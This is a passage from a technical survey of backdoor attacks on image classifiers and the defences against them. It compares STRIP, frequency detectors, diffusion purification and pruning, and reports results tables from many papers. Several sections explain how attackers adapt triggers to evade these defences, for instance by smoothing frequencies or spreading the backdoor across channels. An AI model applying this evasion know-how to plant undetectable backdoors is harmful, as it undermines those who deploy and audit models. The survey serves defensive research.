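TeCo, also from 2023, applies several kinds of damage to the image, such as noise, blur and fog, at increasing severity. For each kind, it records the severity at which the model's prediction first changes. The premise is that a clean image withstands all kinds of damage about equally well, while a trigger is easily destroyed by some and barely affected by others.

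Suppose the predicted label of a clean image changes at severity levels 3, 3, 4 and 3 under four kinds of damage. The standard deviation of these levels is 0.43. The label of a triggered image might change at level 1 under blur and fog but only at level 5 under the other two. That gives a standard deviation of 2, so TeCo flags the image.

If a trigger is so faint that the mildest damage of every kind destroys it, its levels are 1, 1, 1 and 1, with a standard deviation of 0. By this measure it looks more normal than the clean image, so making a trigger more transparent could help an attacker. A trigger that withstands all the damage would escape detection in the same way.

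IBD-PSC, from 2024, changes the model instead of the image. It makes copies of the model and multiplies the parameters of some of their normalisation layers, which adjust the scale of the activations between other layers. It flags the image if the altered copies still assign very high confidence to the label the original model predicted.

The method leaves the pixels unchanged, so it avoids the problem of values reaching 255, but the defender needs access to the model's parameters. It relies on the trigger pushing the activations so strongly towards the target class that the label stays the same under changes that would alter an ordinary prediction. This should be less true of attacks such as Adap-Blend, which are designed to weaken the model's response to the trigger.

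### One perturbation for every image

The method that Xue and colleagues compared with STRIP adds a small perturbation instead of another picture. It relies on a known weakness of image classifiers, which is that a single pattern of slight pixel changes can make a model misclassify most images. The defender calculates such a universal perturbation $\eta$ from 300 clean images by solving

$$\min_{\eta}\ \|\eta\|_\infty\quad\text{such that}\quad f(x_i+\eta)\neq f(x_i)$$

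where $x_i$ is a clean image and $f$ gives the model's label. This is the weakest pattern the search can find that changes the labels of the clean images. The defender adds it to each suspect image and compares the labels before and after. If the label changes, the image counts as clean. If it stays the same, the filter flags the image, because something in it has resisted a perturbation that defeats ordinary content. Each check takes two predictions, compared with 64 or more for STRIP.

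The perturbation must be designed independently of the suspect image. A search for the easiest way to change a triggered image's label would disrupt the trigger, because the label depends on it. A universal perturbation is computed from clean images, so it mainly disrupts natural features. Xue and colleagues compared it with three methods that compute a separate perturbation for each image. On their worst datasets, these methods detected 65.22%, 74.42% and 91.52% of the triggered images, while the universal perturbation detected at least 99.63% on every dataset.

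They also varied the transparency of the trigger:

| Transparency τ | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | German traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 98.80% | 99.70% | 99.96% |
| 0.6 | 95.40% | 98.62% | 99.90% |
| 0.7 | 99.72% | 98.75% | 98.62% |
| 0.8 | 99.37% | 96.30% | 99.07% |

Detection fell by 3.4 points on CIFAR-10 as the transparency rose from 0.5 to 0.8, but on Fashion-MNIST it was lowest at 0.6. With 2,000 test images, chance alone would rarely produce a dip as large as the one on Fashion-MNIST, so it may reflect differences between the trained models. Making the trigger fainter did very little to help the attacker avoid detection.

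The likely reason is that this filter responds to whether the backdoor works, however faint the trigger looks. When a faint trigger fails, the image behaves like a clean one, and only about 10% of clean CIFAR-10 images kept their label under the perturbation. The filter therefore could not have detected 96.30% of the triggered images at a transparency of 0.8 unless the backdoor worked on about 96% of them. Most images that escape detection because of a faint trigger are ones on which the attack has failed.

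The filter's main weakness is false alarms. In the main experiment, it wrongly flagged 9.34% of clean images on Fashion-MNIST, 10.18% on CIFAR-10 and 1.15% on the traffic signs. These rates are suspiciously close to the share of a single class, since the first two datasets have ten classes and the third has 43.

The false alarms may occur because the universal perturbation pushes images into the attacker's target class, which the backdoor makes the easiest to reach. Clean images that already belong to that class would then keep their label, and the filter would flag them. Xue and colleagues do not break the false alarms down by class, so this is a guess. If it is right, the filter would reject nearly all genuine images of the target class, such as real stop signs, which is a more serious problem than the average false alarm rate of 10% suggests.

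### Cognitive Distillation

Huang and colleagues designed their own filter, Cognitive Distillation, to find out how much of an image the model needs. It replaces as much of the picture as possible with random colours while keeping the model's output the same. The filter searches for a mask $m$, with values between 0 and 1, that minimises

$$\|f(x)-f(\tilde x)\|_1+\lambda_1\|m\|_1+\lambda_2\,\text{TV}(m),\qquad \tilde x=m\odot x+(1-m)\odot\delta$$

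Here $f$ is the model's logits or its last activations, and $\delta$ is a random colour that changes at every step of the search. The first term keeps the output the same, the second makes the mask small and the third makes it smooth. The colour is random because replacing pixels with black would make pixels that are already black appear unimportant, including those in a black-and-white trigger.

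The mask usually covers much of the horse in a clean photograph of one but is much smaller for a triggered image, so the filter flags images whose mask is well below the average size for clean images. The search takes 100 optimisation steps per image, so it needs more computation than Xue and colleagues' filter, which makes two predictions.

A patch trigger should produce a small mask, but Huang and colleagues also found small masks for eight attacks that alter the whole image. To check that the masks had captured the important part of each trigger, they poisoned new training sets with only the masked part, about 40% of the image. When they tested the resulting models with the full triggers, the attack success rates hardly changed, and for WaNet and SIG they rose slightly. This supports the evidence from DFST and WaNet that models often learn only a simple part of an elaborate trigger.

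The filter did much better than STRIP on triggers that change the style of an image. Its AUROC on CIFAR-10 test images was 97.34% against the Nashville trigger and 89.80% against DFST. On patches it averaged 94.72%, slightly below STRIP, but results varied widely between networks. On training images with a patch, its AUROC was 100% with ResNet-18 but 74.10% with a 101-layer network of a similar type.

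Attackers who know about the filter can try to enlarge the mask. Huang and colleagues tried this with bigger patches and stronger blended pictures, which lowered detection because the model then used more of the trigger. But a patch had to be about as large as the main object in the picture to evade the filter. Detection also weakened with fainter blends, when the pattern's weight fell below about 2% (a transparency above 0.98). They call this weight "transparency", apparently in the opposite sense. The attack was also becoming less effective at that point. The filter is therefore weakest against very faint or very visible triggers, and most practical triggers fall in between.

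An attacker who controls the training can add a penalty that encourages the model to use every pixel of the triggered image equally. With patch and blended triggers, the filter still had an AUROC above 80%. With style triggers, the penalty produced larger masks, but the attack success rate fell to 40% or less.

An image without a trigger can also have a small mask, because models learn simple shortcuts from unpoisoned data too. When Huang and colleagues applied the filter to a gender classifier trained on CelebA, the images with the smallest masks were disproportionately of people with blond hair or heavy make-up. A filter that rejected such images would treat a bias in the dataset as an attack.

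### Why a fainter trigger is not always harder to detect

The comparison by Pang and colleagues suggests that an attack can be easier to catch because it works with a faint trigger. The table shows the success rates of seven attacks at a transparency of 0.8 and the share of opaque triggers that STRIP and NEO flagged on CIFAR-10. ESB adds a small separate network that detects the trigger and overrides the model's prediction. Adversarial embedding is Tan and Shokri's attack on latent-representation filters.

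| Attack | Attack success at τ = 0.8 | Opaque triggers flagged by STRIP | Opaque triggers flagged by NEO |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESB | 10.3% | 10% | 64% |
| Patch at random positions | 11.5% | 27% | 36% |
| BadNets | 72.4% | 7% | 29% |
| Adversarial embedding | 74.3% | 7% | 28% |
| TrojanNN | 91.5% | 13% | 23% |
| Latent Backdoor | 100% | 91% | 29% |
| IMC | 100% | 99% | 29% |

STRIP caught almost every image from the two attacks that always succeed at a transparency of 0.8, and few from the others. This makes sense because STRIP mixes the input with other images, which makes the trigger fainter. A backdoor that responds to faint triggers will still respond after mixing, so the prediction stays stable and STRIP flags the image. TrojanNN fits this pattern less well, since it succeeded 91.5% of the time but STRIP caught only 13% of its images. The comparison is also indirect, because the two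 columns come from models trained with different triggers.

Pang and colleagues say they fixed the false positive rates in this experiment at 5%, but their more detailed statistics imply other values. For BadNets, STRIP's true positive rate was 7% and 41% of its alarms were correct. With 100 triggered and 100 clean images, that means 7 correct alarms and 10 false ones, so STRIP flagged clean images slightly more often than BadNets images. Its false positive rate was about 10% for the other attacks too. NEO raised no false alarms for most attacks, which makes its 29% look better, but it flagged about 65% of the clean images in the test with randomly placed patches.

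STRIP's 7% on BadNets also conflicts with the results of Huang and colleagues, who measured an AUROC of 97.66% for the same attack on the same dataset. Pang and colleagues retrained a clean model with 1% triggered data, whereas Huang and colleagues trained on a set with 5% poisoned images. This difference in training could affect how strong a trigger has to be before the model responds. STRIP works well if half the original strength is enough, but fails if it takes nearly the full strength.

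In the face recognition experiments of Chen, Liu and colleagues, a model trained with 577 poisoned images, using noise at a transparency of 0.9, responded to nearly all triggers at 0.5, 86% at 0.8 and 28% at 0.9. STRIP's mixing would raise a trigger's transparency from 0.5 to only 0.75, where most triggers should still work and so reveal the attack. It would raise a trigger at 0.8 to 0.9, where most fail. The fainter trigger would probably get past STRIP more often, but its success rate would be about 14 points lower.

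A fainter trigger in the training data has the opposite effect. The model trained on the same noise at 0.8 transparency responded to only 7% of triggers at 0.9, so it would be less sensitive to the weakened triggers that STRIP produces. An attacker who hides the trigger from people checking the training set may make the backdoor easier to detect in use. These estimates are rough because the experiments blended the noise into one face at a time, while a STRIP mixture contains two pictures.

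Pang and colleagues showed that an attacker who controls the training can exploit this. They took a model backdoored with IMC and retrained it on correctly labeled images that carried a faint version of the trigger. The model learned to ignore the faint version and respond only to the strong one. With a 6-by-6-pixel opaque trigger, this lowered STRIP's true positive rate by more than 85 percentage points. However, the backdoor then depended on a strong trigger, which a person would be more likely to notice.

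A defender could give the suspect image more weight in the mixture to preserve more of the trigger. But this would also preserve more of the cat, so the model would make confident predictions on clean images too.

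## Altering the image and inspecting its frequencies

STRIP and similar filters alter copies of an image to detect whether it carries a trigger. Input reformation alters every incoming image without checking for a trigger, and the model classifies the altered version.

### Why fine detail is fragile

Suppose two neighbouring pixels have the values 100 and 104. A faint trigger adds 8 to the first and subtracts 8 from the second, giving 108 and 96. If the defender blurs the image by replacing both pixels with their average, the clean and triggered pairs both become 102 and 102. The blur removes the trigger and loses only the slight difference in brightness between the original pixels.

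Other common operations have a similar effect. Shrinking an image merges neighbouring pixels, and enlarging it again cannot restore the differences between them. Denoising smooths out small isolated changes because they resemble camera noise. JPEG compression represents each small block of an image as a mixture of coarse and fine patterns and saves space by rounding the fine ones more heavily.

A trigger that adds 8 to both pixels would survive the blurring, because the average rises from 102 to 110. Two triggers can therefore change every pixel by the same amount but differ greatly in how well they withstand these operations.

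### Early tests of input reformation

Pang and colleagues tested two such methods on CIFAR-10 with ResNet18. Down-and-upsampling shrinks the image and enlarges it again. Manifold projection passes the image through an autoencoder, a network trained to compress and rebuild ordinary images. The rebuilt image tends to lose anything unusual. The table shows by how many percentage points each method lowered the attack success rate.

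| Attack | Success rate without defence | Reduction from down-and-upsampling | Reduction from manifold projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 93.3% | 2.2 | 6.0 |
| Patch at random positions | 96.7% | 67.8 | 11.0 |
| Reflection | 99.8% | 5.4 | 78.6 |
| TrojanNN | 99.9% | 0.4 | 37.4 |
| Latent Backdoor | 100% | 4.1 | 42.6 |
| IMC | 100% | 0.2 | 16.0 |

Pang and colleagues do not give the transparency for this experiment, but the triggers were almost certainly opaque. The success rates in the table are far higher than the earlier rates at a transparency of 0.8, which were 72.4% for BadNets and 11.5% for the randomly placed patch. The results therefore do not show how well faint triggers survive.

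The resizing was also mild, shrinking each image to 95% of its width, or about 30 pixels instead of 32, so it is unsurprising that most backdoors still worked. The randomly placed patch may have been the exception because a model that must detect a patch anywhere in the image relies more on the patch's sharp outline, but the experiment did not test this.

Down-and-upsampling lowered clean accuracy by 4 to 5 points, and manifold projection lowered it by 11 to 12. An attacker who expects manifold projection can prepare for it. When Pang and colleagues trained IMC on images that had passed through a similar autoencoder, the attack's success rate against the defence rose by 80% with an opaque 6-by-6 trigger.

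Stronger resizing works much better. In *Lite-BD*, Miah and Bi (2026) compared ten alterations on 100 CIFAR-10 images and their triggered versions. Halving the image's width and height and then enlarging it reduced attack success the most on average. Their defence also shrinks the image, but enlarges it with a super-resolution network, which fills in plausible detail learned from other photographs. This step alone reduced the attack success rate from 100% to 4.0% for a 6-by-6 patch and to 6.6% for WaNet. The SIG attack, which uses stripes, still succeeded 95.3% of the time.

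### A colour shift that survives

Jiang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Color Backdoor*, argue that attackers who make their triggers invisible or natural-looking usually give up robustness. Their alternative is to shift the colour of every pixel by the same amount:

$$p'_i=p_i+t$$

Here $p_i$ holds the three colour values of pixel $i$, and $t$ is the shift. The attacker only supplies poisoned data. To choose $t$, they briefly train a substitute model with each candidate shift and prefer shifts that the model learns easily, subject to limits on PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS.

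A uniform shift of the red, green and blue values is an image-space trigger, but the main experiments applied the shift in LUV, a colour system designed to follow human perception. A fixed shift in LUV changes the red, green and blue values by amounts that depend on the original colour, so no stored image could reproduce the effect.

At a poisoning rate of 5%, the attack succeeded on 97.55% of triggered CIFAR-10 images and 98.16% of triggered ImageNet images. Jiang and colleagues also compared it with other attacks on CIFAR-10 under three defences. These were DeepSweep, which retrains the model and alters the test images; ShrinkPad, which shrinks each image by two pixels and adds a black border; and JPEG compression at 75% quality.

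| Trigger | No defence | DeepSweep | ShrinkPad | JPEG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch (BadNets) | 99.98% | 54.64% | 75.20% | 41.56% |
| Blended picture | 96.03% | 53.20% | 17.25% | 16.72% |
| Faint noise ($L_2$-limited) | 99.86% | 15.73% | 12.21% | 9.23% |
| WaNet | 96.14% | 45.66% | 57.13% | 13.05% |
| Reflection (Refool) | 92.47% | 86.37% | 93.51% | 44.57% |
| Photo filter | 99.14% | 85.56% | 92.57% | 23.16% |
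| Colour shift | 97.55% | 87.64% | 93.61% | 96.89% |

The faint noise supports their argument, since all three defences nearly eliminated it. The evidence on style triggers is weaker. Reflections and the photo filter did about as well as the colour shift against DeepSweep and ShrinkPad, and JPEG was the only defence that made them fail more than half the time. The plainly visible patch also lost more than half its success rate under JPEG, so a visible trigger will not necessarily survive.

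The colour shift may be robust simply because it is uniform and so changes neighbouring pixels together, as in the example where both rose by 8. Jiang and colleagues credit their search for the best trigger, but in that search they measured only how easily a model learned each shift and did not apply any of the defences.

The obvious countermeasure is to shift the colours of each incoming image at random. In 50 trials, the attack's success rate sometimes fell sharply and sometimes stayed high, because the random shift helped only when it opposed the attacker's. With hue and saturation varied during training, the attack still succeeded on 91.09% of triggered CIFAR-10 images.

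It is much less certain whether people would notice the shift. The main evidence that it looks natural is the three similarity measures and some sample pictures, with no test on people. Jiang and colleagues explain the backdoor's survival by saying that original and triggered images have "two extremely different color styles", which fits poorly with a trigger meant to go unnoticed.

A single tinted photograph could plausibly come from a badly adjusted camera. Someone checking the training data would have more evidence of tampering, because at a poisoning rate of 5% on CIFAR-10, about a third of the images labelled with the target class would share the same tint, and many of the tinted images would show the wrong object.

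### Purification with diffusion models

Newer defences try to rebuild the detail that an alteration removes. They use diffusion models, image generators that learn to turn noisy pictures into clean ones. ZIP (2023) blurs the image and uses a diffusion model to restore it, while SampDetox (2024) adds noise and then removes it. Miah and Bi compared both with Lite-BD on CIFAR-10, using ResNet-18. The table shows the attack success rates after each defence.

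| Trigger | ZIP | SampDetox | Lite-BD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch, 6 by 6 pixels | 100% | 98.8% | 2.4% |
| Blended picture | 6.4% | 6.3% | 2.3% |
| WaNet | 5.4% | 5.4% | 5.2% |
| BppAttack | 4.7% | 4.4% | 1.3% |
| Stripes (SIG) | 92.0% | 30.7% | 35.6% |
| Smooth pattern | 74.8% | 40.0% | 1.6% |

The diffusion models removed the warp and the colour rounding, which are hard to see, but left the most conspicuous trigger, a solid 6-by-6 square, almost untouched. Miah and Bi suggest that the models reconstructed it. The square is large enough to remain recognisable after blurring or added noise, and a generator may reproduce it as part of the scene.

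Purification also damages clean images. Average clean accuracy was 93.3% without a defence, 88.2% with Lite-BD, 87.9% with ZIP and 77.9% with SampDetox. Lite-BD took about 0.05 seconds per image, compared with 1.7 for ZIP and 6.2 for SampDetox.

On German traffic signs, however, Lite-BD did worse than SampDetox. It left the patch with a success rate of 54.4%, compared with 24.2% for SampDetox, and its average clean accuracy was 82.6%, compared with 87.5%. Miah and Bi point out that the diffusion models had been trained on the datasets used in the tests, whereas their super-resolution network had not. Lite-BD's decision rule may also contribute to the errors. It treats a changed label as a sign that a trigger was removed, so when an alteration only causes the model to make an error, Lite-BD can replace a correct label with a wrong one.

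One way to limit the damage is to repaint only the suspicious parts of an image. *Beyond Small Patches* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026) presents TRIM, which divides the image into regions and repaints them one at a time. If repainting a region changes the prediction, TRIM flags it as a possible trigger. It then repaints all the flagged regions together. TRIM skips large regions because they probably contain the main object.

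Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy report attack success rates as low as 1.16% and clean accuracy of up to 87.87%. These best results may not come from the same experiment. They also tested blended triggers, but the method should work better on local ones. A uniform colour shift puts the trigger in every region of the image, so repainting a small region would leave most of the trigger in place.

Defenders can also purify the training set before the model learns the backdoor. Xiang and colleagues tested their invisible attack, InvLBA, against DataElixir, which does this with diffusion models. The attack success rate fell from 98.27% to 78.28% on their CIFAR-10 subset and from 72.44% to 51.20% on their ImageNet subset. InvLBA's images come from an image generator, so they may already look like typical generator output, and a similar model may therefore change them little.

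### An image as a sum of waves

A defender can also inspect fine detail instead of removing it. The usual tool is the discrete cosine transform (DCT), which rewrites an image as a sum of wave patterns. Low-frequency waves change slowly across the image, like a sky that gradually darkens. High-frequency waves alternate between light and dark every pixel or two and contribute to sharp edges and fine texture.

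If $g_{x,y}$ is the value of the pixel at position $(x,y)$ in an $N$-by-$N$ image, the strength of each wave is

$$D_{j,k}=w_jw_k\sum_{x=0}^{N-1}\sum_{y=0}^{N-1}g_{x,y}\cos\!\Big[\tfrac{\pi}{N}\big(x+\tfrac12\big)j\Big]\cos\!\Big[\tfrac{\pi}{N}\big(y+\tfrac12\big)k\Big]$$

The numbers $j$ and $k$ set the wave's frequency in each direction, and $w_j$ and $w_k$ are fixed scaling factors. Inverting the transform recovers the pixels exactly.

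For two pixels, the DCT amounts to taking their average and half their difference, which is the high-frequency part. The clean pair of 100 and 104 has an average of 102 and a half-difference of 2. The triggered pair of 108 and 96 has the same average but a half-difference of 6. The trigger changed each pixel by only 8 out of 255 but tripled the high-frequency part.

In natural photographs, neighbouring pixels usually have similar values, so low frequencies dominate. In *Rethinking the Backdoor Attacks' Triggers*, Zeng, Park and colleagues (2021) cite classic studies in which the average strength of a frequency component fell roughly with the square of its frequency, and they saw a similar gradual decline in their own data. Such photographs therefore have little high-frequency content that could hide a trigger's traces.

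### Traces at high frequencies

Zeng and colleagues examined eight kinds of trigger and found strong high-frequency traces in all of them, though the causes differed. A patch has sharp edges, which take many high-frequency waves to reproduce. Blending two unrelated pictures makes neighbouring pixels less alike. Faint calculated noise often consists of high frequencies. Image generators leave traces when they enlarge a small internal representation into a full picture.

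They then trained a small network to recognise these traces, using the DCTs of clean images and of the same images after random alterations, such as a coloured block, added noise, a shadow or a faint second picture. The detector needs neither the attacker's trigger nor access to the classifier. For comparison, they trained a second version on the pixels. The table shows the share of triggered CIFAR-10 images that each version flagged.

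| Trigger | Using frequencies | Using pixels |
|---|---|---|
| White square (BadNets) | 90.50% | 1.38% |
| Blended cartoon | 96.30% | 30.90% |
| Watermark (TrojanNN) | 99.99% | 72.19% |
| Faint noise ($L_2$-limited) | 99.99% | 56.46% |
| Noise on a few pixels ($L_0$-limited) | 100% | 0.00% |

The accuracy figures imply that both versions flagged about 2% of clean images, so the comparison is fair. The exact triggers were new to the detector, but it had trained on the same types of alteration, including white blocks and blended pictures. Zeng and colleagues chose the training alterations because they resembled known attacks.

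The average detection rate across all datasets was 98.5%, but the false alarm rate varied much more and was about 12% on German traffic signs. When Zeng and colleagues applied the CIFAR-10 detector to those signs without adjustment, it caught almost every trigger but flagged about 63% of the clean images. How much fine detail is unusual evidently depends on the dataset. Adjusting the detector with 100 clean signs reduced false alarms to about 17% in most tests, but detection of the blended cartoon fell from 96.18% to 45.67%.

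### Triggers designed around frequencies

Zeng and colleagues also showed how an attacker could avoid these traces. Blurring an ordinary pattern gave an average success rate of only 75.54%. They instead calculated small changes that moved a trained model's predictions towards one class, removed the high frequencies from each change and added the results together. At a poisoning rate of 10%, this smooth trigger succeeded on 97.25% of CIFAR-10 images. On traffic signs, the original detector caught only 55.31% of the triggered images.

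Zeng and colleagues recovered much of this loss by retraining the detector with the smooth trigger, which raised its detection rate on traffic signs to 85.53%. On CIFAR-10, the retrained detector cut the attack's success rate to 19.72% and caught an average of 89.37% of smoothed triggers it had not seen. Retraining it on a simpler blurred pattern had helped only with that pattern.

FTrojan, from Wang, Yao and colleagues (2022), in *An Invisible Black-box Backdoor Attack through Frequency Domain*, takes a different approach, adding the trigger at chosen frequencies:

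1. Separate the image's brightness from its two colour channels, where people are less sensitive to small changes.
2. Apply the DCT to the colour channels in blocks of 32 by 32 pixels.
3. Add a fixed amount, 30 for small images, to one middle frequency and one high frequency.
4. Convert the result back into an ordinary image.

With the usual scaling of the DCT, this changes each colour-channel value by at most about 4 out of 255. The attack had an average success rate of 98.78% on five datasets and lowered clean accuracy by 0.56 points. Its PSNR on CIFAR-10 was 40.9 decibels, compared with 23.8 for a white patch. The attacker designs the trigger in frequencies, but it corresponds to a fixed pixel pattern, so it is still an image-space trigger.

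FTrojan uses a middle and a high frequency as a compromise. Wang, Yao and colleagues explain that blurring can erase a high-frequency trigger, while a strong low-frequency one may become visible. JPEG, for example, commonly stores colour at half the resolution by averaging blocks of 2 by 2 pixels. Even before any rounding, this would remove more than 99% of FTrojan's higher frequency but leave about half of the middle one.

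*Check Your Other Door! Creating Backdoor Attacks in the Frequency Domain* (2021) chooses the frequencies to which the model is most sensitive, and also proposes two defences that alter an image's frequencies. DUBA (2024) responds directly to detectors like that of Zeng and colleagues by aiming to hide the trigger in both the pixels and the frequencies. *3S-Attack* (2025) aims to hide it in both of these and in the features the model uses to recognise objects.

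Later defences can still use frequencies. One method described in *3S-Attack* uses k-means to group images by their frequency patterns, and needs no information about the trigger or the target class. Lite-BD has a second stage for triggers that survive resizing. This stage divides the frequencies into bands, removes one band at a time and checks whether the model's prediction changes.

Miah and Bi tested the two stages separately on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images per attack. The smooth trigger of Zeng and colleagues still succeeded 94.4% of the time after resizing, but only 21.1% after frequency filtering. For the SIG stripes, the rates were 95.3% and 3.2%. The patch still succeeded 98.2% of the time after filtering, probably because its sharp edges spread its signal over many bands and removing one leaves the rest. With both stages together, the smooth trigger succeeded 11.1% of the time in this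 test but 1.6% in the main comparison, and Miah and Bi do not explain the difference. They mention DUBA but did not test it, so these results do not show whether band filtering would stop it.

### What "invisible" means to a filter

A high-frequency change to an image is harder for a person to see than an equal low-frequency change, but much easier for a frequency filter to detect, because the filter compares the strength at each frequency with the normal range for clean images. Suppose clean images typically have a strength of 1,000 at some low frequency and 10 at some high one. Adding 30 to each raises the first by 3%, well within the ordinary variation between images, but makes the second four times as large.

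*Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* warns that defences tuned to visible patches can fail badly on blended and frequency-based triggers. The reverse also happens. In the diffusion results, ZIP and SampDetox removed faint triggers but left a patch. Whether a trigger is invisible therefore depends on the observer and on which images that observer considers normal.

PSNR cannot show whether a frequency filter would detect a trigger. Adding 30 to a single DCT coefficient produces the same mean squared error at any frequency, as long as no pixel reaches the limits of its range. Two triggers can therefore have the same PSNR even though one is hard to distinguish from the image's natural low frequencies and the other is far above the normal level for its frequency.

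## Whether hiding a trigger in one place exposes it in another

Some researchers suspect that a trigger that is hard to see in the image will be easier to find inside the model. The argument has four premises:

1. A smaller change to the image gives the model less to react to.
2. If the attack still has a high success rate, the model must be more sensitive to that change.
3. Greater sensitivity leaves a larger trace inside the model.
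4. A defender can measure that trace.

Xu and colleagues make this argument briefly in their 2025 paper on Grond, an attack designed to hide in the image, the latent representation and the model's weights. Citing earlier work, they note that invisible triggers can be more noticeable in the latent representation than the visible triggers of BadNets and Blend. They conjecture that invisible triggers need more influential features to succeed because they change the pixels less.

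### How small a trigger can be

*A4O* (2025), which presents an attack with several triggers, supports the idea that a smaller change has less effect on the model. The attack success rate fell as the researchers gradually weakened the trigger at test time, for example by lowering the blend ratio of a blended picture or the strength of a warp. However, the models had been trained on the full-strength trigger, so the test doesn't show how well a model trained on a weaker trigger would respond to it.

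The main objection is that a trigger's size matters less than how unusual it is. Wang, Kundu and colleagues studied triggers that add the same pattern to every image (*Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective*, 2023). They proved that an attack's success depends on the share of poisoned data, the trigger's size and direction, and the distribution of clean images. The most effective direction is the one in which clean images become rare fastest. If clean images do not vary at all in some direction, a trigger in that direction can be arbitrarily small and still work.

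In the original BadNets experiment, the corner pixel was black in every clean digit, so raising it from 0 to 1 on the 0-to-255 scale would in principle separate triggered images from clean ones perfectly. But the weight on that pixel would have to be 255 times as large for the model to respond as strongly as it would to a white pixel. A tiny trigger can therefore work only if the model is very sensitive to it, as the second premise predicts.

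The proof assumes two classes, an attacker who only supplies data, and clean images that become steadily rarer with distance from the class average. It defines success by comparing the model's errors with a clean model's, so it does not predict a particular attack success rate.

Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026) similarly found in *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* that, in their model, a trigger of fixed strength works best in the direction in which clean data vary least. For example, a shift of 8 units is only 0.2 standard deviations in a direction where clean images have a standard deviation of 40, but 4 standard deviations in a direction where they have a standard deviation of 2. In photographs, the directions with little variation are mostly fine details, which frequency filters can pick up. A small but efficient trigger may therefore be detectable in the image itself, without inspecting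 the model.

### Sensitivity and trigger strength

Flynn and colleagues also calculated how a model's sensitivity depends on the strength of the trigger in training. In the simplest case, if $\alpha$ is that strength, the sensitivity is approximately

$$h(\alpha)=\frac{A\alpha}{B+C\alpha^2}$$

where $A$, $B$ and $C$ depend on the data and the poisoning rate. To see the shape of the curve, set all three to 1. The sensitivity is then 0.4 at a strength of 2, rises to 0.5 at a strength of 1, and falls back to 0.4 at a strength of 0.5. A strong trigger makes the poisoned examples so easy to classify that the model needs little sensitivity to it. A very weak one has too little influence on training.

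The second premise therefore holds only above a certain trigger strength, where the model's sensitivity peaks. Below that strength, fainter triggers make the model less sensitive and the attack weakens. With more poisoned data, the peak occurs at a fainter trigger. Four times as many poisoned images roughly halve the strength at which it occurs.

The formula applies to a linear model with two classes, normally distributed data and a trigger nearly unrelated to the difference between the classes. Flynn and colleagues also tested ResNet-18 on two CIFAR-10 classes, with 5% of the images poisoned and a 2-by-2-pixel trigger. They kept the test trigger fixed and varied the strength of the training trigger. The success rate, averaged over 25 runs, again peaked at an intermediate strength.

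An attacker can also exploit a model's existing sensitivity to certain patterns. Grond's trigger is a universal perturbation, a single pattern that pushes many images towards the target class. The attacker computes it on a separately trained clean model and changes each pixel value by at most 8 out of 255. Because the pattern resembles features that ordinary models use, Xu and colleagues expect the backdoor to require fewer conspicuous changes to the network.

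A comparison of network designs suggests that this choice of pattern matters. Tajalli and colleagues ran eight attacks on three architectures using CIFAR-10: ResNet18, VGG16 (another convolutional network) and ViT-Small (a transformer). The table shows the success rates for five of the attacks.

| Attack | ResNet18 | VGG16 | ViT-Small |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Blend | 99.8% | 99.66% | 98.96% |
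| WaNet | 98.5% | 99.40% | 22.12% |
| BppAttack | 99.8% | 59.52% | 3.47% |
| Grond | 92.9% | 85.00% | 100% |

The failures of WaNet and BppAttack on ViT-Small are consistent with the idea that a small change gives a model less to respond to, but the size of the change cannot explain why WaNet failed and Grond succeeded every time. Their overall changes to the image ($L_2$) were close, at 1.42 for WaNet and 1.62 for Grond. ViT-Small was also a weaker classifier than ResNet18, with a clean accuracy of 80.62% before any attack, compared with 94.7%.

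Failed attacks can look well hidden. BppAttack's silhouette score was 0.500 on ResNet18 but 0.174 on ViT-Small, probably because the backdoor did not form on ViT-Small.

### Spreading the trace across the network

Xu and colleagues looked for traces of a backdoor by measuring how much each channel (the set of activations that one filter produces) changed when they added the trigger to clean images. They call the average change trigger-activated change, or TAC. In backdoored models, some channels changed far more than the others. A defender can weaken the backdoor by removing or retraining these channels, even if the trigger is invisible.

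Grond is designed to prevent this concentration. After each pass through the training data, it calculates an upper limit on how much each channel can amplify a change in its input. This limit, called UCLC, depends only on the weights. If a channel's UCLC is too far above the average for its layer, Grond replaces that channel's weights with the layer's average weights.

Suppose nine channels have a UCLC of 2 and one has a UCLC of 12. The average and standard deviation are both 3. If the attacker sets the limit at two standard deviations above the average, the limit is 9, so the last channel loses its special weights. As training continues, the backdoor has to spread over more channels. Ten channels that each contribute 1 can affect the answer as much as one that contributes 10, but none of them stands out. The main objection to the third premise is therefore that greater sensitivity does not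 have to leave a concentrated trace.

Xu and colleagues tested Grond and 12 other attacks against four defences that prune channels and five that retrain the model. The table shows average success rates after the defences for nine of the attacks on CIFAR-10 with ResNet18. Before the defences, all nine succeeded at least 98% of the time.

| Attack | What the attacker controls | After pruning | After retraining |
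|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | Data | 33.90% | 29.81% |
| Blend | Data | 39.71% | 62.04% |
| AdvDoor | Data | 44.56% | 57.38% |
| Adap-Blend | Data | 66.10% | 33.34% |
| Narcissus | Data | 84.53% | 64.19% |
| WaNet | Training | 2.59% | 1.55% |
| BppAttack | Training | 7.39% | 8.08% |
| DFST | Training | 28.44% | 9.24% |
| Grond | Training | 91.71% | 93.44% |

WaNet and BppAttack were much easier to remove than the more visible BadNets and Blend, which fits the trade-off argument. But the attacks also differ in what the attacker controls. Among the 12 other attacks, those that only poison data all kept an average success rate of at least 33.90% after pruning, while those that control the training or edit the model all fell to 28.44% or less. The second group includes DFST, whose sunset style is plainly visible. The results could therefore reflect the training method more than the visibility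 of the trigger.

AdvDoor weakens the visibility explanation. Like Grond, it uses a calculated perturbation as its trigger, but it survived pruning better than both BadNets and Blend. The ranking also changed on a 200-class subset of ImageNet, where WaNet had an average success rate of 49.24% after three defences, compared with 31.04% for BadNets and 18.19% for Blend.

With 5% of the CIFAR-10 training images poisoned, as in the table, Grond's success rate stayed above 80% against each of the nine defences. At lower poisoning rates, its lowest success rate was 76.92%. A backdoor with a small trigger can therefore be hard to remove. But spreading the backdoor over many channels does not necessarily hide it in the latent representation. At 5% poisoning on CIFAR-10, Tajalli and colleagues measured a silhouette score of 0.435 for Grond, higher than WaNet's 0.382 and slightly below Blend's 0.473.

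### Ten attacks measured in three spaces

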